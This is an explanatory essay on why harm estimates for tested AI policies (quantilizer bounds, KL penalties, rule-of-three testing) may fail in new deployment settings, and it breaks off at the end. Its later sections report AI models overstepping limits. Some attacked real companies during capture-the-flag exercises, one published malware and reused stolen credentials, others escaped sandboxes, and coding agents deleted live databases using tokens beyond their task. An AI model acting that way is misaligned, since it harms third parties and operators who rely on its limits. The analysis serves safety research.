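# Why a harm estimate for a tested AI policy may fail in a new deployment setting

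## What is a validated reference policy, and what does its harm estimate say?

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Given a situation, it assigns a probability to each possible action, and these probabilities make up its action distribution. Faced with an angry email, a customer-service system might apologise with probability 0.7, offer a refund with probability 0.29 and delete the customer's account with probability 0.01. A reference policy, which some papers call a base distribution, is a policy that developers trust enough to use to constrain a second system. The second system pursues some goal harder, but developers restrain it from choosing very differently from the reference policy. The reference policy counts as validated once someone has produced a harm estimate for it, which is a measurement of how often it does harm or how much harm it does on average.

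Developers want a reference policy because the goals they write down are incomplete. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a system that learned to maximise its score in a pinball video game by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely and keep earning points. A system that copied human players would use this trick only about as often as they do, but it would also score no better than they do. The proposals discussed here therefore allow a limited departure from the reference policy in exchange for better results.

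The reference policy can come from recorded human choices. For the pinball game, Carey took 380 recordings of human play from a public dataset. For two simpler control tasks, a car stuck between hills and a hopping robot, people played the games specifically to provide data, producing 901 and 3,835 recordings respectively. These recordings are a sample of what the players do, and the probabilities with which they choose each action remain unknown.

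A language model is already a policy, so developers do not have to reconstruct one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over responses to a given query, and each response is an action. Developers often train the model further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to increase a score called the reward. Their reference policy is the model before this training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is often a model already trained on example answers. Developers can draw as many responses from it as they can pay for, and can compute the probability of each.

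### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a simple form of limited departure from the reference policy in 2015. Her quantilizer, as MIRI's *New paper* describes it, ranks the reference policy's actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top few per cent. The fraction it keeps is called q. "Top 1%" here means 1% of the reference policy's probability, however many distinct actions that covers, and the quantilizer keeps the reference policy's relative odds among those actions. It copies the reference policy when q = 1, and as q shrinks towards zero it comes to choose the best-scoring action that the reference policy might take.

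Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the reference policy, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its cost, which is zero or more. The guarantee then takes three lines:

1. Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, because the quantilizer drops the low scorers and scales up the rest by at most 1/q.
2. Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q, because c(a) is never negative.
3. Adding up over all actions, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's expected cost.

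So the expected cost of a quantilizer is at most ten times that of its reference policy when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. If c(a) is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, the expected cost is the probability of harm, so the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to cause harm as its reference policy.

The inequality holds for every non-negative cost, including costs the designer never thought of, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful to use it. It describes the worst case. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 actions under the reference policy do harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from the best-scoring 1,000. In the worst case, all the harmful actions score well, as the pinball trick did, so they make up 100 of those 1,000 and the harm rate is 10%. If none of them scores well, the rate is zero.

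The bound on harm depends on the condition that costs are never negative. Carey splits a system's true performance into the reward that the designer wrote down and a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that the hidden loss, averaged over the human demonstrations, is at most some number k. The idea is that a teacher who forgets to mention a requirement will still respect it in practice. If the hidden part can only subtract from performance, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q.

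The 1/q rule can fail when actions have hidden benefits. Suppose half the actions under a reference policy do 100 units of unseen damage and the other half bring 100 units of unseen good. The policy's average hidden loss is zero, so the rule would limit a quantilizer's average hidden loss to zero as well. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may keep exactly the damaging half, and then it loses 100 units every time. By Carey's theorem, if an action's hidden benefit can reach c, the guaranteed limit on loss rises by c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 0.01. If hidden benefits and losses have no limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrations keeps any guarantee. The 1/q rule therefore needs an estimate that counts harm alone, without subtracting benefits.

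Carey also tested quantilizers in three games. They did better than systems trained purely on the written reward in all three, but only one quantilizer, on the hopping robot with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. In pinball, the only game that met the theorem's condition on hidden rewards, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments were small, and the theorem does not strictly cover the programs, which only approximated a true quantilizer because they learned from a finite set of recordings.

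### The KL penalty, a looser restraint

Developers of language models usually restrain them in another way, by subtracting a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is β × KL(P‖D), where P is the policy in training, D is the reference policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all actions of P(a) × ln(P(a)/D(a)). This is the average change in an action's log probability from D to P, weighted by how often P takes each action.

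Because KL is an average, it can stay small while one rare action becomes far more likely. Suppose the reference policy takes an action with probability one in a million, and a new policy takes it one time in a thousand but leaves the relative odds of all other actions unchanged. The KL is about 0.006. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6, so by this measure it is much further from the reference policy. But it can raise that action's probability to at most one in ten thousand. If the action does a million dollars of damage, its expected cost rises from $1 to $1,000 under the new policy, and to at most $100 under the quantilizer.

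Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. When a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some other policy can have an arbitrarily high average for that quantity with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. When the quantity is light-tailed, a small KL keeps its average close to the reference policy's. They study reward, and the two reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but the theorem is about distributions in general, so it also applies to harm.

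A KL limit does constrain how much the frequency of harm can change, but not how severe the harm is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a standard inequality to show that the probability of a bad output can change by at most the square root of KL/2. At a KL of 0.006 that is about 5.5 percentage points, so if the reference policy does harm 0.1% of the time, the trained policy could do harm up to 5.6% of the time. The bound doesn't show whether harm goes up or down, ensures a low harm rate only if the reference policy's own rate is low, and assumes that both policies receive the same mix of prompts.

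The penalty also doesn't cap how far a policy can move from the reference policy, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a large departure. Some recent large-scale training runs have succeeded with no explicit KL penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### Where the harm rate comes from

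Both restraints use the reference policy's harm rate as an input. To measure it, testers run the policy on many test cases, judge each action against a written definition of harm, and count the harmful ones. Three harmful actions in 1,000 suggest a rate of about 0.3%. A count of zero is harder to interpret, and it is the usual result for a trusted policy.

A policy that takes no harmful actions in n tests may still have a harm rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence range for the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and describes its use when a suspected side effect never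 appeared in a drug's trials.

For an AI policy, 3,000 tests without harm give an upper limit of 0.1% on the harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to the prompt collections that developers commonly use. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, can support a limit no lower than 0.57%. A model that does harm once in a thousand responses would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

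Even the 0.1% limit is too low if the tests resemble one another. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will tend to handle the others well too. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, a test set carries only about 29% of the information its size suggests. Three thousand prompts are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.34%.

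Accurate judging matters as much as good sampling. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises anyone who finds a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The first question applies directly to AI tests. If the judge, human or machine, misses half of all harmful actions, the true upper limit on the harm rate after 3,000 tests with no detected harm is 0.2%.

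A harm estimate also depends on what the testers count. Kaur's example is the published documentation for Claude 2, an Anthropic model, which reports harmful answers on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the documentation doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so outsiders can't calculate the rate that applies to users. Also, a test that finds no harm limits only how often harm occurs, not how bad a single harmful action could be. An estimate of expected harm therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the worst case is bounded.

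Together, the two calculations guarantee a harm rate of no more than 10% per action for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a reference policy with a limit of 0.1%. With the clustered prompts, the upper limit is 34%. The real rate may be far lower, but the developer cannot promise that from these tests. To promise 1% at the same q, the developer needs a limit of 0.01% on the reference policy, which takes about 30,000 independent clean tests. An "action" here may be one reply or a whole task, and the choice matters a good deal when a system quantilizes step by step.

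### The parts of a setting

All these figures come from tests, and the tests took place somewhere: with particular software attached, particular people typing, and a particular point at which the task ended. Everything around the policy that affects what it does, or what follows from what it does, makes up its setting. For the customer-service system of the first paragraph the parts might look like this:

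| Part of the setting | What it covers | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The functions the system can call | From email alone to email and payments |
| Permissions | What a tool call may read or change | From viewing accounts to editing them |
| Horizon | The number of actions before a person checks or resets the system | From one reply to a forty-step case |
| Users | Who sends requests, and what they want | From hired testers to the general public |
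| Instructions | The standing orders the system works under | From "ask before refunding" to "close cases quickly" |
| Connected systems | The other software and agents that respond to its actions | From a practice database to the live one |

None of these changes alters the policy itself. The model may be the same file, with the same name and test report. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the logs that companies keep of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling tools. These logs describe the system as it currently runs, so an undeclared change to a tool, or to the model behind an unchanged name, makes them unrepresentative.

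The 1/q rule assumes that the reference policy's action probabilities (D) and the cost of each action (c) stay the same from test to use. A new tool or a wider permission can change either one. The arithmetic from 0.1% to 10% would still be correct, but the 0.1% would have been measured in a different setting.

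## Why does a harm estimate hold only for the setting in which it was made?

A harm estimate is one number, but three things determine it: the situations a policy meets, the actions it chooses in them, and the damage those actions do. Let s stand for a setting, x for a situation and a for an action. The expected harm per decision in setting s is

H(s) = Σₓ Σₐ P_s(x) × π(a|x) × C_s(x, a)

where the sums run over all situations and all actions.

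P_s(x) is the probability that situation x comes up in setting s. (The P in the KL formula stood for a policy instead.) A situation contains everything the policy receives before it acts: the user's message, the standing instructions, the list of available tools, and any documents or earlier messages. An angry email with the standing instruction "ask before refunding" is therefore a different situation from the same email with "close cases quickly".

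π(a|x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation x. It has no subscript s because the policy can respond only to what x contains. If two settings present exactly the same situation, the policy has the same action probabilities in both.

C_s(x, a) is the average harm from taking action a in situation x. It accounts for what happens after the choice and for what the policy could not see when it chose, such as whether the database is live or who the user really is. It is an average because the same action in the same visible situation can turn out well or badly.

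Testers can't tell from an average harm rate which situations lead a policy to do harm. For example, two customer-service policies might each have a measured harm rate of 0.1%. The first does harm every time a customer asks to merge two accounts, which happens in 0.1% of the test cases, and never otherwise. The second does harm 0.1% of the time in every situation. If merge requests grow to 10% of the traffic, the first policy's harm rate rises to 10%, while the second's stays at 0.1%.

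### Three routes to greater harm

The simplest way for harm to rise is through C. The policy meets the same situations and acts the same way in them, but its actions now do more harm. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill does little harm in a laboratory but can do much more in the home of a person who needs assistance. A recording of the robot's movements might look the same in both places.

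The merge requests show a second way an estimate can fail, through a change in P. The policy behaves as before in each situation, but some situations become more common and others less so, which changes its overall mix of actions. This often happens because the users are different. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises most safety evaluations for testing isolated prompts and responses, when safety in real use depends on who the user is and what they want.

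New users can also change C. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same query may be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question about a lock, both are the same situation x, so the policy is equally likely to answer either person. Their different intentions affect C, which averages over everyone who sends that text. If one sender in 1,000 misuses the answer during testing and one in 20 does so after public release, the average harm from answering rises fifty-fold, even though the text of the questions and answers is unchanged.

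The third route is through the policy's input. When an operator adds a payments tool, the input usually includes a description of the tool, so every input is now one that the testers never tried. The function π is unchanged, but nobody has observed its values for these inputs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and user workflows among the strong influences on a model's behaviour, and concludes that nobody can assess safety separately from the surrounding system.

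In the formula, this third route is also a change in P, because probability moves to situations that had none in the tests. When only the proportions of situations change, a developer may be able to reweight the old records, which still show what the policy does in each situation. The third route needs separate treatment because the records contain no cases of the new situations to reweight.

A medical study gives some idea of how much the input can matter. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models from several families on radiology multiple-choice questions, under conditions that included no reference material and clean supporting evidence. The deployment condition explained more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did. The clean evidence somewhat inflates this result because the people who wrote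 it knew the correct answers, and the researchers treat that condition as a ceiling. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from hospital work. But the errors were answers the models chose, so the conditions affected them by changing the input x to the policy π(a|x).

Only the first route leaves the action distribution unchanged. Real changes tend to combine all three. When a payments tool is added, for example, the model reads a new tool description, customers start asking for refunds they used to request by phone, and a mistaken payment does more harm than a mistaken email. The effects multiply, so if a dangerous situation becomes three times as common, the policy becomes twice as likely to err in it, and each error does ten times as much harm, the expected harm from that situation rises sixty-fold.

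### Where the policy ends and the setting begins

Using the formula requires deciding what counts as the policy. Language models usually act through a scaffold, which is software that assembles their inputs and carries out their tool calls. *AI Safety* (2026) allows the assessed system to be either a model alone or an agent that includes its scaffold and guardrails.

Suppose a model issues a destructive command once in 10,000 tasks, and a filter blocks 90% of these commands. An analyst who treats the model alone as the policy will record a probability of one in 10,000 and a lower average harm per command, since most commands are blocked. An analyst who includes the filter will record a probability of one in 100,000 and the full harm of each command that gets through. Both get the same H. If an operator switches the filter off, only the second analyst will count this as a change of policy,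 and will therefore know at once that the old estimate no longer holds.

Published safety arguments do not always specify the policy and setting they cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails, so outsiders do not know which π the argument covers. The case applied to "internal deployment" but did not give full details of which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight, so outsiders cannot fill in P or C.

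### The quantilizer guarantee in a new setting

The 1/q rule survives a change of setting. Applying it to the quantilizer (Q) and the reference policy (D) in each situation, and averaging over the situations in setting s, gives

H_Q(s) ≤ H_D(s)/q

for every setting s. The quantilizer must sample from what the reference policy would do in the new situations, and both must meet the same mix of situations. The second condition can fail over a long task, where earlier actions affect which situations come later.

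H_D(s), on the right-hand side, is the reference policy's expected harm in the new setting. But the developer has measured that policy's harm only in the test setting, and the theorem doesn't relate harm in one setting to harm in the other.

A different algorithm would not solve this. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* recounts a second result of Taylor's, that without more information about the hidden losses, no strategy has a better guaranteed limit on them than the quantilizer. In the argument, an adversary chooses where the hidden loss falls. If a strategy multiplies some action's probability by more than 1/q, the adversary puts all the loss on that action. If a strategy takes an action that the reference policy never takes, its loss has no limit. The measured average loss under the reference policy still restricts the adversary. A change of setting can remove even that restriction,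 since it can make an action that the reference policy takes regularly cause a new loss.

The KL penalty has a similar limitation. It doesn't account for the harm an action causes, so it stays the same when a live database replaces a practice one. Developers also compute it on their training prompts, so even if its average there is small, the trained and reference policies may diverge much more on new prompts.

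### From a sandbox to production

Developers often test an agent in a sandbox, a copy of the live (production) systems where mistakes have no outside effect. Suppose the reference policy issues a destructive command in one out of 10,000 tasks and does nothing else harmful. The command causes 1 unit of harm in the sandbox, such as the $1 cost of restoring a disposable copy, and 5,000 units in production.

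| | Sandbox | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the command under the reference policy | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Cost of the command | 1 | 5,000 |
| Reference policy's expected cost per task | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Highest probability under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit on the quantilizer's expected cost per task | 0.01 | 50 |

The policy is unchanged, and so is its harm rate, if that means how often it runs the destructive command. But at 1,000 tasks a day, the limit on the quantilizer's expected losses rises from $10 to $50,000 a day. Expected losses could reach that limit if, for example, the goal is to free up disk space.

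The developer can't restore the old limit by choosing a more cautious q. Even at q = 1, which is plain imitation, the expected cost is 0.5 per task, fifty times the limit of 0.01 that the sandbox tests supported. At q = 0.01, that limit would hold only if the reference policy issued the destructive command no more than once in 50 million tasks. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 150 million independent tests with no destructive commands.

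This example is easy in one respect because the factor of 5,000 is known. If situations and action probabilities stay the same, and the harm from each action rises by at most a factor of m, total expected harm also rises by at most a factor of m. A developer who could list every harmful action and limit how much the harm from each could increase could therefore multiply the old estimate by the largest of those limits to get an upper bound for the new setting.

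The method fails for any action that did no harm in the tests. Suppose the sandbox's email tool discards every message, and that in one task out of 500 the policy emails a customer's records to the wrong address. Nobody receives the email, so a judge who scores actual damage records zero harm. If each such email does 2,000 units of harm in production, these emails add 4 units to the expected harm per task, eight times as much as the destructive command. If each does 20,000, they add 40. The sandbox estimate is 0.0001 in either case because the emails contribute nothing to it, so no finite multiple of the estimate is sure to cover the new harm.

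The quantilizer's guarantee has the same problem. Counting each email as 2,000 units of harm raises the limit at q = 0.01 from 50 to 450. If the testers had logged the emails as forbidden actions, whether or not anyone received them, they would at least have the one-in-500 frequency and could multiply it by the harm per email in production once they knew it.

### Harm compared with what would have happened anyway

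C also depends on a baseline. An outcome is a harm only in comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and a count of outcomes doesn't include that comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%. But treatment 1 causes no deaths, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated.

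Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action, which here is giving no treatment. Harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, or zero if they would have been no better off. Expected harm is the average of this amount over the possibilities. On a scale where a life saved has a value of 1, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1.

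An objective is factual if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Survival rates are factual objectives, and so are the reward functions that developers learn from human feedback. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much overall expected benefit and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if a policy could maximise it and still take a strictly harmful action.

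Richens and colleagues' main theorem is that every factual objective becomes strictly harmful under some shift in outcomes. The shift alters only how outcomes follow from actions, so it changes only C in the three-factor formula. The theorem requires a condition they call outcome dependence, which means that in at least one context there are a default action and two others, and the best result of each is better than the worst result of any other. When the objective is the person's own utility function, the default and one other action are enough. The condition would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated, but few people have preferences like that. Richens and colleagues also assume that there is a single decision and that no unobserved factor influences both the action and the outcome.

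Two hypothetical worlds show how the proof works for these treatments. In both, 80% of patients survive under either treatment and 50% survive without treatment. In the first world, the harms are as above, 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. In the second, everyone who dies under treatment 1 would have lived untreated, so its harm is 0.2, while treatment 2 stays at 0.1. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both worlds because the survival rates are identical. It therefore cannot rank treatment 1 higher in the first world and lower in the second, as it would need to do to choose well. Retraining the system in the second world would not help, since the new data would contain the same survival rates.

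The theorem shows that a harmful shift exists for each objective, but it does not show that any particular change, such as a move from sandbox to production, is harmful. The proof also restricts the agent to two options, neither of which is simply the default. Without that restriction, the theorem would not hold for an objective that always rewarded the default action, because an action cannot do harm compared with itself. However, a system that never departs from the default is of little use.

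Richens and colleagues also give an example using a model fitted to trial data for the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Their objective rewards average improvement and penalises variability between patients. In the trial data, variability rises with the dose, so this objective leads to lower, less harmful doses. They then alter the model so that untreated patients vary widely and higher doses reduce the variation. In the altered model, the objective leads to a dose with less benefit and more harm than maximising average improvement alone would, however small the penalty on variability. Penalising variability reduced harm in the original setting only because the two were correlated there.

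So repeating the tests in the new setting may not be enough to estimate harm if the judge counts only outcomes. In the two imaginary worlds, a count of deaths would give 20% for treatment 1 both times, while the share of patients it harmed rose from zero to 20%. Survival data can still provide an upper limit. The share of patients who die under a treatment but would have lived without it cannot exceed either the share who die under it or the share who survive without it. This limit is 20% for both treatments, which is safe to rely on but doesn't distinguish them.

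The 1/q rule also applies to harm defined in this way, because such harm is never negative. Even if a quantilizer ranks its options by a factual objective that has become harmful, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. But again, this bound depends on the reference policy's harm in the shifted world.

The choice of default is disputed. Beckers and colleagues, who proposed a rival definition of harm, objected that Richens and colleagues make the verdict depend on which action counts as normal. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, like a placebo in a drug trial, and does not imply moral approval. Either way, the choice has a large effect on the estimate. In Richens and colleagues' model of the disease, treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but compared with treatment 2 it harms the 16% of patients who die under treatment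 1 and would have lived under treatment 2. A hospital that already offers treatment 2 and one that offers nothing could therefore reach different harm estimates for the same drug in the same patients.

### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer safety questions about a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never sees. To make sure the model never helped a phisher, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails.

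In the formula, this argument concerns the cost C. The phisher and the honest office worker present the same x and receive the same a, but the cost differs because of something outside x and a. No change to π can separate the two cases, since π depends only on x. The same is true of the disinformation example, in which a propagandist asks for accurate summaries of news stories and adds the misleading context afterwards.

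Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect its argument to apply less strongly to accidents and other failures, which would include an agent that deletes a database by mistake. They also name exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. C is high in every setting for an action like producing these images, so a developer can reduce the harm everywhere by making the model less likely to take it.

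Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model directly. He thought other interventions belong at the level of the system or the deployment. His argument concerns the policy, π. If training makes a model ask for confirmation where it used to delete files, this reduces the harm from deletions wherever the model works, provided that asking never does more harm than deleting.

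That proviso holds for many actions, but not all. Refusing to discuss drug doses may prevent an overdose in one setting and delay treatment in another, in which case whether the change to the model was an improvement depends on C. O'Keefe is right that developers can make a model safer in many settings at once, but its harm rate still depends on the setting.

Some evidence supports him on how much models differ. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tried to get harmful content out of AI systems and found that apps inherit the baseline safety of the model they are built on. Attempts succeeded about 2% of the time against Anthropic's model and 62% of the time against Google's Gemini, so an operator's choice between these models affects safety. This is compatible with the radiology study, where the deployment condition mattered more than the model family, because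 the audit compared models under hostile requests, while the radiology study also varied the material that the models received. Both studies measured how often models gave harmful or dangerously wrong answers, which is π at particular values of x, but not the harm those answers caused.

Safety engineers have long used all three factors. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, and calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety, the usual focus of work on frontier models, covers questions such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. Upstream tests can show what a model can do or tends to do in the situations tested, but someone else must still estimate P and C.

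An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling and argues that harm comes from how the parts of a system interact. After Hurricane Katrina, a focus on a broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The harm from a levee failure depends on what lies behind the levee, just as the harm from a destructive command depends on what the command can reach. The developer in the sandbox example can report that the command occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and an operator who presents the model with the same situations can use that figure, but the harm figure of 5,000 has to come from someone who knows the production system.

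## How can unchanged actions do more harm under wider permissions?

Wider permissions can make an action more harmful without making it more frequent. This happened by accident several times in 2026. AI models attacked real organisations during exercises that testers had built around fictional ones, and coding agents deleted live databases during routine work.

### Hacking exercises on an open network

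Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises. Testers invent a scenario and hide a secret, the flag, on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. This harms nobody on a sealed network. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that some of the machines were connected to the internet. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew that this was false. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional.

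Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them a model had broken into real systems, and between them the six runs affected three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company's system was real. In two, it argued that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for this reason.
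- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation and kept to that conclusion.
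- An internal research model could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later found evidence that this target had nothing to do with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

The models ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic later found in tests that the filters on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents.

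This is close to a natural experiment, in which an accident changes a condition that a researcher would otherwise have to change on purpose. The models had the same instructions and task as they would have had on a sealed network, because nobody knew the connection was open. A break-in that would have done no harm on a sealed network exposed a real company's data. In the three-factor formula, the cost C of the action rose from zero, as it did for the misdirected emails in the sandbox example.

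These incidents were not a controlled experiment. Anthropic searched for runs that had gone wrong and did not report how the same models behaved in matching runs on sealed networks. The open connection also changed what the models saw. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, but on a sealed network it would not have found that company. Because the three models worked on different exercises, the exercises could explain the differences between them. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

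The total of 141,006 counts runs in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did, so six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a harm rate for models with internet access. The search was also incomplete. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January, bringing the count to seven runs. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

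Other developers had similar trouble that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to a test. OpenAI's models instead exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so their wider access resulted from their own actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case at the UK AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took unauthorised actions online.

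### Whether the models would have stopped if they had known

By September, Anthropic had backed away from its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. If the July explanation fully accounted for the attacks, a policy might do less damage once it could tell that the systems were real.

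In one experiment, researchers repeatedly took the Mythos 5 transcript, cut it off just before the model committed to publishing the package, edited the evidence, and let the model continue. When the signs that the internet was real were stronger, the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of continuations.

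The research model's restraint also looks less dependable than it did in July. When Anthropic replayed the model's transcript from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. It never backed off when the transcript contained a made-up company name, but always did when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

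These tests have weaknesses. The model continues from a transcript that already contains its own bad behaviour, and in the longer continuations another model simulates the computers it interacts with. The tests are still closer to a controlled experiment than the incidents are, because the model and the task stay the same while the evidence varies. They suggest that an operator cannot count on a policy to become more careful when its actions become more harmful, at least without plainly telling it about the change.

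Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If somebody opens a connection by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a claim that there is no internet access becomes false. However, instructions can become less effective as a model continues working. A reminder of which machines were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

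### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task.

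Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. Railway, the company that hosted the database, carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. With a narrower token, Railway's system would have refused the request. The agent would still have attempted to violate its written rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked, but it would not have succeeded.

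The volume held both the live data and the backups, so the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

Railway's account differs on tokens and backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. He also says that Railway kept separate disaster backups off-site and recovered all the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the recovery came two days after the deletion, so the final loss was days of disruption rather than three months of bookings. Railway's website already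 delayed such deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since added the same delay to the route that the agent used.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the agent misjudged its own permissions, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, as Anthropic found with its own models.

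A similar loss two months earlier depended on a single file. Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), who runs online data engineering courses, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages, and its destroy command deletes everything on that list.

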